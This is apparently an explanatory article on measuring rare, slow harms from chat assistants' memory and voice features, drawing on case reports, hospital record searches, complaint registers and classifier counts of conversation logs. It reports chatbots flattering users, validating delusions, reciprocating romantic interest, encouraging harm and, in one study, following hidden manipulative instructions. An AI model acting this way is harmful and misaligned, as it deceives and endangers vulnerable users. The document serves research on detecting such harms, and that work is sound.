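# Detecting rare and slow manipulation harms from AI usage data: base rates, comparison designs and sample sizes

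## What has to be measured, and why it is hard

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text or speech in reply to a user. The companies that run these assistants record the conversations, the time and length of each session, the features each user has switched on, and the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that some users give a reply. These records, called deployment telemetry, are an obvious place to look for harm because they cover a great many people and are a by-product of running the service. But they leave out nearly everything that happens after the user closes the app. For example, a company can see that somebody talked to its model for three hours a night in March, but it normally can't see that the same person had emptied a savings account by June.

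Two features make this gap more worrying. One is persistent memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to later ones. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes that the model wrote mostly when users asked it to remember something. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats without a user's request, and a 2026 redesign made that process the basis of the memory system. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for long-term memory, notes that Claude and Gemini also have cross-session memory.

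The other feature is the voice channel, or spoken conversation with the model. Older versions of ChatGPT's voice feature waited for the user to stop talking before answering. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time, murmurs "mhmm" while the user is talking, and can stay quiet while the user thinks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week through Voice, Dictation and similar features. Voice use almost doubled between July and November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI anunció el fin de los modos de voz Advanced y Standard* (2026).

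A model that knows a user's history, or sounds like an attentive friend, might gradually gain influence over that user across months, in a way that no single conversation would reveal. Neither feature is harmful in itself. Remembering that someone is vegetarian, for example, makes a model more useful.

### Why tests before release can miss it

Companies test a model before release, usually on a fixed set of prompts or short scripted conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) argues that this format is poorly suited to mental health harms, because harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, while the newer multi-turn tests tend to use about five turns. Some tests are longer. In a 40-turn OpenAI evaluation that the paper describes, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation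 grew, which a five-turn test could hardly have shown.

Memory can carry a doubtful claim from one conversation into later ones, so measuring longer conversations isn't enough. Most tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, look at the next reply. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines what happens when an agent writes a user's doubtful claim into its notes and a later chat, with no access to the original conversation, treats the note as established. The paper offers 1,600 multi-turn tasks for detecting this. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), which covers three popular memory systems, also reports that memory may increase sycophancy. OpenAI's published evaluation of ChatGPT's memory tests whether the model recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. A system could score perfectly on all three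 while repeating a user's false belief back to him for a year.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a test of voice models that used audio from users who had agreed to share it. OpenAI transcribed the audio, generated the new model's responses and graded them for safety. It chose cases that the older voice models had handled poorly, so the scores don't show how often failures occur in ordinary use. On emotional reliance, where a higher score is better, the older Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.88 and the larger GPT-Live model scored 0.82, a drop that could be due to chance.

 

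People preferred GPT-Live to its predecessor in comparisons that lasted five to ten minutes each. A slow effect would have to show up in the longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance that OpenAI has announced for after launch.

Fixed tests and measurements of live use can also give opposite results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than its predecessor on a fixed test of emotional reliance (0.785 against 0.812) but better in live use. The live result came from an A/B test, in which a random share of users gets the new version, and had high statistical confidence. The two results needn't conflict, because the fixed test consists of near-worst-case conversations, while the live measurement covers whatever users type. But both grade the model's replies and don't directly measure harm to users.

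### Manipulation, change and harm

Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, similarly defines it as persuasion that bypasses someone's capacity to reason, for instance by playing on a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers evidence and leaves the person free to weigh it. The study's definition also includes the word "deliberately", which is hard to apply to a language model because logs don't record intentions, and in practice the researchers counted observable tactics.

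They then divide the harm into process harm and outcome harm. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, which disrespects the person's judgement whether or not it works. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their own interests. So there are three things to distinguish: manipulative behaviour by the model, a change in the user's beliefs or actions, and harm to the user.

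Manipulation, a change in the user's beliefs or actions, and harm can each occur without the others. Suppose a model falsely tells a user that an investment offer ends tonight. If the user ignores the claim, the model has behaved manipulatively but changed nothing. If the user buys and the investment does well, the manipulation has changed what the user did without causing a financial loss. Honest advice can also persuade someone to buy an investment that then collapses, which is a loss without manipulation.

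The DeepMind experiments show how weakly the first two can be related. The team tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, in nine studies on public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Then they either chatted with the model for at least five turns or, in the control group, read static cards that favoured one side. In some chats the researchers told the model to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative tactics. In others they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

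A second language model, which the team had checked against human annotations, searched the public policy chats for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It flagged at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies under the manipulative instructions and in 8.8% under the milder ones. In public policy, both versions had a larger effect than the cards on three of the four measures of belief and behaviour. The two versions did not differ significantly from each other, although a difference would be expected if the tactics were what persuaded people. The manipulative instructions strengthened existing beliefs more often in finance and reversed them more often in health. Across the policy chats, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change of belief, while maligning other groups was associated with more.

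This is good evidence against using a count of tactics to measure their effect, but it is much weaker evidence about harm. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, and the outcome measure counted any change of mind, including changes produced by good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues also note that they studied only text and left highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work, which limits how far the results apply to memory and voice. Google DeepMind (2026) has also added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, based on what a model is capable of doing.

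Telemetry has a different limitation, because the company sees little beyond the conversation. A marker is a sign in the data, such as language of dependence, that may or may not accompany real harm. An outcome is what happens to the person, such as a delusional episode, a financial loss or a broken relationship. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Who's in Charge?*, their analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. They mainly rated a conversation's potential to distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They also looked separately for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user writing that he regrets following the model's advice. Privacy rules limited them to single transcripts, and someone who acts on bad advice may never come back to say so.

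A fuller transcript doesn't solve this problem either. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They want researchers to link chats to health records, with consent.

### Three questions and some vocabulary

The question of whether a feature such as memory or voice is harming users can mean three things. The first is how often a given marker or outcome occurs, which a good count can answer. The second is whether the feature makes it occur more often, which requires a comparison. The third is whether the feature caused a particular person's harm. That is the sort of question a court has to decide, and population data bear on it only indirectly.

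Both causal questions are hard to answer because they depend on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the exposure. For example, a woman might start talking to a voice assistant every night after a divorce and, four months later, break off contact with her sister. Knowing whether the assistant caused the break would require observing the same woman go through the same divorce without it, which is impossible. The answer could also depend on whether the comparator is typing to the same model, phoning a friend or sitting alone.

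A comparison group can stand in for the missing alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company switches memory on for 10,000 randomly chosen users, leaves it off for another 10,000, and learns what happens to all of them over six months. Thirty people in the memory group and 20 in the other group suffer a certain serious outcome. The risk ratio, which is the risk in the exposed group divided by the risk in the comparison group, is 1.5. Ignoring chance variation and assuming that memory protected nobody, about 20 of the 30 would have suffered the outcome anyway, but the data don't show which 20.

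Studies often follow people for different lengths of time, so epidemiologists measure observation in person-years. One person-year is one person observed for one year. Ten thousand people followed for six months contribute about 5,000 person-years, and 30 new cases among them give a rate of 6 per 1,000 person-years.

A confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, allowing for chance. (Strictly, if researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value.) In the illustration, the interval for the risk ratio runs from roughly 0.85 to 2.6, so the data are compatible with slight protection and with more than a doubling of risk. Very large samples give much narrower intervals. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actually distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, with an interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. That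 interval accounts for sampling error but not for classifier error or users who never returned.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If memory truly raised the risk from 20 to 30 in 10,000, the hypothetical experiment would reach the usual threshold of statistical significance only about three times in ten. The other seven times, the company could truthfully report no significant effect. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-5.1. Undesired replies were so rare, and the A/B tests so small, that it warned of wide error bars.

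### Four difficulties

The first difficulty is that base rates are low. A base rate is how often an outcome or marker occurs in a population over a stated time, whatever its cause. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as extremely rare, so small differences in measurement can change the reported figures substantially.

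The outcomes also take a long time to appear. Two of the fatal cases that Morrin and colleagues describe came after months of conversation with ChatGPT, far longer than a typical product test lasts.

People who are lonely, ill or in crisis may use these features most, seeking out long nightly conversations. Heavy users could therefore fare worse than light users even if the product had no effect on them.

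Finally, researchers often lack a counterfactual because companies give a feature to everyone. OpenAI is extending its new memory system to free users as a shared foundation for all accounts. Infobae reports that on 11 December 2026 OpenAI will also withdraw the two older ChatGPT voice modes and move the people who had chosen them to GPT-Live. After that, apart from a few functions that still depend on the older technology, no users will remain on the old voice modes to compare with those on GPT-Live.

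## Case reports, complaint registers and clinical records

We learn what happens to users after they close the app mostly from doctors, relatives and the users themselves, often starting with a report on a single patient. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media carried coded messages about a mission. After six weeks on an antipsychotic drug he had improved little, and his parents reported that he had grown secretive and spent most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have worsened his illness or interfered with treatment, but it is very unlikely to have started the illness, because his delusions came before the heavy chatbot use.

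Another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, names substance use as a rival explanation in its title. It concludes that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and wasn't the primary cause.

Case reports are good at revealing harms that nobody was looking for, and they can suggest how a harm comes about, especially if the patient shares the chats. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. After a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest in its next three messages. Without similar logs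 from users who came to no harm, we can't tell whether a 70% rate of sycophancy is unusual.

### Accounts from users and their families

A larger collection comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbot use. Between August 2025 and February 2026, its website form received 237 responses from users and their relatives, partners and friends. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) discarded duplicates and responses with too little detail, leaving 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts.

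Pairs of clinicians read each account and rated each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. They rated delusions as present in 102 of the 185 accounts. Of those 102, 50 also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Over half of all the accounts mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned a relationship breakdown, a fifth mentioned a hospital admission, and four described a suicide.

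The raters disagreed fairly often. On delusions, they gave the same rating in 70.8% of accounts. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa for delusions was 0.52, which implies that the raters would have agreed about 39% of the time by chance. It was also 0.52 for whether the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs, and only 0.35 for whether the illness was new. A third rater settled the disagreements, but a different team could easily have reached a number quite different from 102. Raw agreement overstates reliability, especially when what is being rated is rare. The raters agreed 93.5% of the time about harm to other people, but kappa was just 0.27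 because they mostly agreed that there was none.

Users and their families also told rather different stories.

| Feature rated as present | First-hand accounts | Second-hand accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Social isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| First episode of a mental illness | 32% | 59% |
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 38% | 26% |
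| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

Morrin and colleagues suggest that people having a delusional episode may not recognise it, and that families may mostly report the severe or conspicuous cases. Families see the person's isolation but may never see the chats, which could explain why they rarely mention the chatbot encouraging harm.

Some gaps come from the questionnaire. For example, 55% of first-hand accounts mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of second-hand ones, but the second-hand form had no question about diagnoses. The pooled figure of 32% is therefore probably too low, and it is weak evidence that chatbots mostly harm previously healthy people. The second-hand form also had no question about memory or voice, so those accounts provide very little information about either feature.

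The dates are also hard to interpret. In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began in the spring and summer of 2025, around the time of changes to ChatGPT's behaviour and memory. But the form opened that August, when people could easily remember harms from those months. Morrin and colleagues describe their results as preliminary signal detection and warn against reading them as evidence of prevalence or cause.

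### Searches of hospital records

Hospital records avoid part of this problem, because they don't depend on anyone deciding to complain about a chatbot. In a study published in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, which they got by asking ChatGPT how people usually mistype its name. The records held more than ten million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*).

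The search turned up 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read them all and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Eleven of these had worsening delusions. In six cases the chatbot seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts, or the patient had asked it about methods of self-injury. Five patients used chatbots to fixate on calories, which aggravated their eating disorders. There were also a few cases of mania and of compulsive use by people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A monitoring system designed only to catch delusions would have missed most of the 38. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

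*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, *JAMA Psychiatry*, October 2026) reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. The search covered notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. The team searched for AI-related keywords, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and then read the notes by hand, which left 73 patients. Seventeen of them had used AI in a neutral way, for instance to find recipes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. In the remaining 28, the raters judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis.

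Those 28 patients are 0.013% of the 215,712. The two raters agreed 86.1% of the time, a figure the paper doesn't correct for chance agreement, and a third rater settled their disagreements.

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users and 8 of the 28 patients with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. This is probably the study's most useful result, because it suggests where to look next. However, note-taking habits could explain some of the difference. Doctors ask patients in a first episode what has changed lately, and patients with ten years of appointments have had many more chances to mention a neutral use of AI, such as asking for a recipe.

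A first psychotic episode also doesn't mean the person was well before. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had already been in a psychiatric hospital. The raters classified only three as previously healthy people in whom a chatbot set off new symptoms, and 18 as people whose existing symptoms a chatbot made worse.

Bergson and colleagues also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. The months after the release make up about 57% of the study period, so about 16 cases would have fallen there if cases had been spread evenly over time. Chatbot use and press coverage were also growing, which could explain some of the difference. The researchers say their design can't establish causation.

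### Does 0.013% match OpenAI's figures?

Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's report that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It's hard to see how, since the 0.01% is a share of messages rather than people, and the 0.07% of users is about five times the share of patients found at Vanderbilt.

The time windows also differ. The Vanderbilt figure counts cases over 40 months, whereas OpenAI's covers one week. Someone who had one terrible month in 2025 could be included in the first but would be missing from most weekly counts.

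The two counts also define cases differently. OpenAI counted possible signs of psychosis or mania whatever their cause, which would include people who were ill before they used ChatGPT. Vanderbilt counted a patient only if they had a diagnosis, a note mentioned the chatbot, and two raters (or a tiebreaker) thought the chatbot had made things worse.

Most importantly, the hospital figure comes from psychiatric patients and OpenAI's from ChatGPT users in general. Psychosis should be far more common among the patients, so if both methods measured the same thing equally well, the hospital figure should be much higher. A close match would therefore be a reason to suspect that the hospital notes miss most cases.

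The Danish study shows how easily two percentages can match even when they measure different things. Its 38 patients out of 54,000 are 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's weekly share of users. But the Danish figure covers almost three years, and fewer than a third of the 38 had worsening delusions.

Bergson and colleagues describe the Vanderbilt percentage as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, but they divided by everyone who received mental health care. If, for illustration, one in 20 of those patients had a psychotic disorder, the percentage among patients with psychotic disorders would be 0.26%, or twenty times the Vanderbilt figure. Chance variation in the count of 28 is a smaller concern, since it gives the Vanderbilt figure a 95% interval of about 0.009% to 0.019%.

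### What never gets written down

All of these percentages depend on someone mentioning the chatbot and someone else recording it in the notes. According to Petrova, doctors in the Danish system don't routinely ask patients about their use of technology. The search found mentions of chatbot use, helpful or harmful, in the notes of only 0.23% of patients. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, by contrast, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health. The figures aren't directly comparable, because those surveys covered the general public in Germany and the UK and chatbot users in the United States, and the Danish records begin before ChatGPT came out. But even if only 5% of the Danish patients had ever used a chatbot (a hypothetical figure), the notes would mention it for fewer than one in 20 of those 2,700 users.

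*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, points out that some patients tell their doctor that they use a chatbot but leave out what they have said to it.

The trend in recorded cases is hard to interpret because the share of cases that the notes miss changes over time. The Danish notes contain more and more mentions of potentially harmful chatbot use, but in Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of the technology. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (2026) now offers clinicians a structured way to ask patients about their AI use. This would probably be good for patients, but if a hospital adopted the framework in January, recorded cases would jump in February even if chatbots had become no more harmful.

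Publicity distorts voluntary reports even more. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, compare two sets of complaints about ChatGPT from the spring of 2025. Examples of its exaggerated flattery spread quickly on Twitter, partly because they were funny and almost any user could produce one, and OpenAI withdrew the update responsible. Reddit threads about people developing spiritual delusions over several weeks led to no comparable action. Complaints about harms that build up slowly in a few vulnerable people are less likely to spread widely.

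News coverage can then feed back into the data. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which is based on news stories, has an entry for the Danish study titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). The entry treats 38 patients as one event and describes chatbot use as leading directly to harm, although the Danish researchers had explicitly said they hadn't shown this.

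### How drug safety handles the same problem

Drug regulators have worked with this sort of evidence for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them spontaneous reports, which are reports of suspected side effects that don't come from a study. The United States collects these reports in FAERS for drugs and VAERS for vaccines. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues explain in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that manufacturers must report to FAERS, while doctors and patients may choose to. The reports alone don't show how many people took a drug, or how many had the side effect and didn't report it.

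The reports can still be used for disproportionality analysis, which checks whether a side effect makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs. The table below applies this method to an imaginary public register of 10,000 chatbot complaints, using invented numbers.

| | Reports of delusions | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on | a = 40 | b = 960 |
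| Memory off | c = 180 | d = 8,820 |

Delusions make up 4% of the reports from people with memory on and 2% of the rest. Dividing one by the other gives the proportional reporting ratio, which is 2. The more common measure is the reporting odds ratio:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (40 × 8,820) / (960 × 180) ≈ 2.04

Its 95% confidence interval is

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

which here runs from 1.44 to 2.89. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a 2026 study of two cancer drugs, uses a typical rule: flag a side effect if there are at least three reports of it and the lower end of the interval is above 1. Memory would be flagged.

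That makes it a signal, or a reason to investigate, but it does not show that memory doubles the risk. The table counts only reports, and it could look the same if memory were harmless. Suppose that 1 million people have memory on and 9 million have it off, and that 2 in every 10,000 people in both groups have a delusional episode during the year. That gives 200 episodes with memory on and 1,800 with it off. Now suppose that, after a newspaper story about memory and delusions, one in five of the episodes with memory on leads to a report, compared with one in ten of the others. The register then receives 40 reports with memory on and 180 with it off, exactly as in the table, even though the true risk ratio is 1.

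Unrelated complaints can also distort the reporting odds ratio. Suppose another 2,000 people complain that memory brought up something embarrassing. Then b rises to 2,960 and the ratio falls to 0.66, with an interval entirely below 1. Memory then appears to protect people from delusions, even though nobody's mental health has changed.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows what one must assume to infer a group's risk from reports. Dividing the group's share of the reports by its share of all users gives a ratio, β. One must then assume that the group files at most b times as many reports per actual case as the average user (this b is unrelated to the b in the table). Under that assumption, the group's risk is at least β/b times the average. In the paper's example, a group is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75 and reports at most 25% more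 readily than average, so its risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

The imaginary register shows how much the method's result depends on b. People with memory on are 10% of users but account for 18.2% of the delusion reports, so β is 1.82. An analyst who assumed the same limit of 1.25 would conclude that these users' risk was at least 1.45 times the average, when it is actually equal to the average. The assumption failed because the newspaper story made their episodes 1.82 times as likely as average to be reported. The analyst could not learn this from the register; someone would have to contact a sample of users and ask about episodes they never reported.

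The method also requires knowing what share of all users had memory on. A company has that number in its telemetry, but an outside register usually wouldn't have it.

Despite these weaknesses, spontaneous reports have caught real problems. Dai, Raji and colleagues cite myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors first noticed individual cases, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Vaccine harms are easier to trace, though, because there is a record of who was vaccinated and on which day. Persistent memory, by contrast, works in the background for months, and a user may not know that it's on. Researchers also apply the same ratios to slow side effects, as in *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, but somebody still has to suspect the connection and report it.

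### Is anyone building this for chatbots?

There are many proposals for a public reporting system but, so far, no established one. Clinicians writing in Psychiatric Times (2025) said they knew of no systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. In the June 2026 version of their paper, Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public reporting system in mainstream use that collects individual experiences with a particular AI system and analyses them together. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database collect separate events, mostly from the news. The Human Line Project's form is closer to such a system, but a support group runs it and can't compel companies to act.

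Their own proposal would let users or relatives report a pattern as well as a single bad reply, for example that a model has been telling someone's partner for two weeks that they are a "chosen one". Analysts would look for patterns across the reports, and certain patterns would trigger action, such as withdrawing a model. Whether the company or an outside body should run the system is an open question. A company knows when it changed a feature and can fix the problem, but it can also define the problem narrowly or ignore it. An outside body is more independent but knows little beyond what the reports contain. For memory and voice features, the best arrangement might be an outside register with a legal right to the company's user counts.

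Gailmard and colleagues favour mandatory reports from developers for a short list of severe events and voluntary reports for everything else. They warn that a purely voluntary system tends to miss events, and that vague criteria make serious reports hard to find among trivial ones. A voluntary system is especially likely to miss slow harms, because a developer can't report an outcome it never sees.

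The American Medical Association also asked Congress in April to require continuing safety monitoring and adverse event reporting for chatbots (MedCity News, 2026). *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (2026) calls for a public register open to health professionals, consumers and families. A model state law, ALEC's *Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act*, would give legal protection to suppliers that register a policy explaining, among other things, how users can report bad experiences. But the act deals with mental health chatbots, while most cases in both the King's College London and Vanderbilt studies involved ChatGPT, a general assistant.

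Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on borderline cases as well as confirmed ones. Borderline cases are conversations that looked worrying but led to no reported harm, so no register of complaints could supply them. Researchers could then check which patterns in the 19 harmed users' logs also appear in the chats of people who reported no harm.

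## Counts of harmful patterns in conversation logs

Without waiting for complaints, companies can have a language model read a large sample of their conversation logs and count the conversations that look harmful, including ones nobody reported. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic have published one of the most detailed counts of this kind. The rates they found are low, so even a small number of mistakes by the model could change them a lot.

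### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

The team randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as plain coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. Three scales measured the potential for harm: whether the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs (reality distortion), whether the user was handing moral judgements to Claude (value judgement distortion), and whether the user was handing personal decisions to Claude (action distortion). On the reality distortion scale, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild and confirming a delusion about a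 government plot is severe. Four more scales covered the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude, reliance on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority.

If a conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion, Opus also checked for signs that the distortion had happened. For example, a user might act on a false belief, or send a message Claude had drafted and then write "it wasn't me".

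| Finding | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Apparent actual reality distortion | 0.048% | 720 |
| Apparent actual action distortion | 0.018% | 270 |
| Apparent actual value judgement distortion | none found | 0 |
| Severe user vulnerability | about 1 in 300 | 5,000 |

(The 720 aren't a subset of the 1,140, because Opus also checked conversations with moderate potential.)

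The overall rates depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of software conversations, which made up roughly 40% of the total. If software conversations doubled and nothing else changed, the share of conversations with a problem found mostly outside software would fall by nearly 30%, even though just as many people would be having those conversations.

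The study also provides some evidence that the distortion usually happens when users look for agreement, get it, and build further beliefs on it, often becoming more extreme as the conversation goes on. Claude rarely made things up.

### Do users object?

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. To look further back, the researchers applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

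On each of the three scales, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations with signs of actual reality distortion. Ratings were well below average only for conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements, and those signs were often the user's own expressions of regret. A company that relied on thumbs-down ratings to detect harm would therefore tend to miss satisfied users who had come to believe something false.

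This makes high satisfaction scores poor evidence that a feature is harmless. It doesn't prove that users prefer distorting replies, because they never saw a different reply to the same message.

Conversations rated as having moderate or severe potential for harm became more common during the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Signs of actual distortion also rose that summer, then fell towards the end of the period.

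Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May may have contributed to the rise, but a change caused only by a release should appear more abruptly than this one, which took several months. A shift towards personal topics can't be the whole explanation either, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems.

The people leaving ratings may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 500 are complaints about bad code and 20 others are worrying. If Claude gets better at coding and the complaints halve, the worrying share rises from 2% to 2.7%, even though there are still only 20 such conversations. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, and they don't attribute the rise to any model. Repeating the December count on ordinary traffic every few months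 would at least remove the effect of who leaves ratings.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The weekly figures that the Vanderbilt team compared with its own hospital count come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also has estimates for suicidal intent and emotional attachment:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
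|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide row mixes two definitions, since the share of messages includes implicit signs and the share of users doesn't. The rows also overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

OpenAI describes these as initial estimates that may change materially as its definitions and methods improve, and warns that later figures may not be comparable. It also says its system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. It gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The post doesn't report what share of OpenAI's own flags were false. Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied the 0.07% by 800 million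 weekly users and got 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania, a figure that includes any false alarms in the 0.07%.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated these estimates since. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users above 900 million and describes new simulated tests, but gives no new rates of distress among users. OpenAI more recently reported that newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses about self-harm, but that figure comes from simulated conversations, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. A first report on teenagers found that they spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% talked to it for over three hours straight (The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*). These figures measure use, and a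 low average is compatible with a small group of very heavy users.

According to a leaked internal OpenAI document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those are about relationships and other interpersonal problems. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the New York Times report on the document. These figures give a sense of how many conversations could go wrong, but they count conversation topics rather than harmful patterns.

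Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users to get about 639,000, and identified roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those 38,000, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The 9% has a much smaller denominator than the rates from December. As a share of all 639,000 conversations, it is about 0.5%. It measures flattery by Claude, whether or not the user believed it.

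In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames the large companies' deliberate opacity for much of the gap in public knowledge.

### When most of the flags are wrong

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. We usually want to know a third number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are real. This depends on how common the real cases are. If π is the true rate, the share of conversations flagged is

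p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

The first term is the real cases caught and the second is the false alarms, so

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / p

Suppose that 0.05% of conversations are harmful, and that a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. In a million conversations, the classifier would catch 450 of the 500 harmful ones. It would also wrongly flag about 1,000 of the other 999,500. In total it would flag about 1,450 conversations, or 0.145%, and only 31% of those would be harmful. On a test set in which half the conversations were harmful, about 99.9% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

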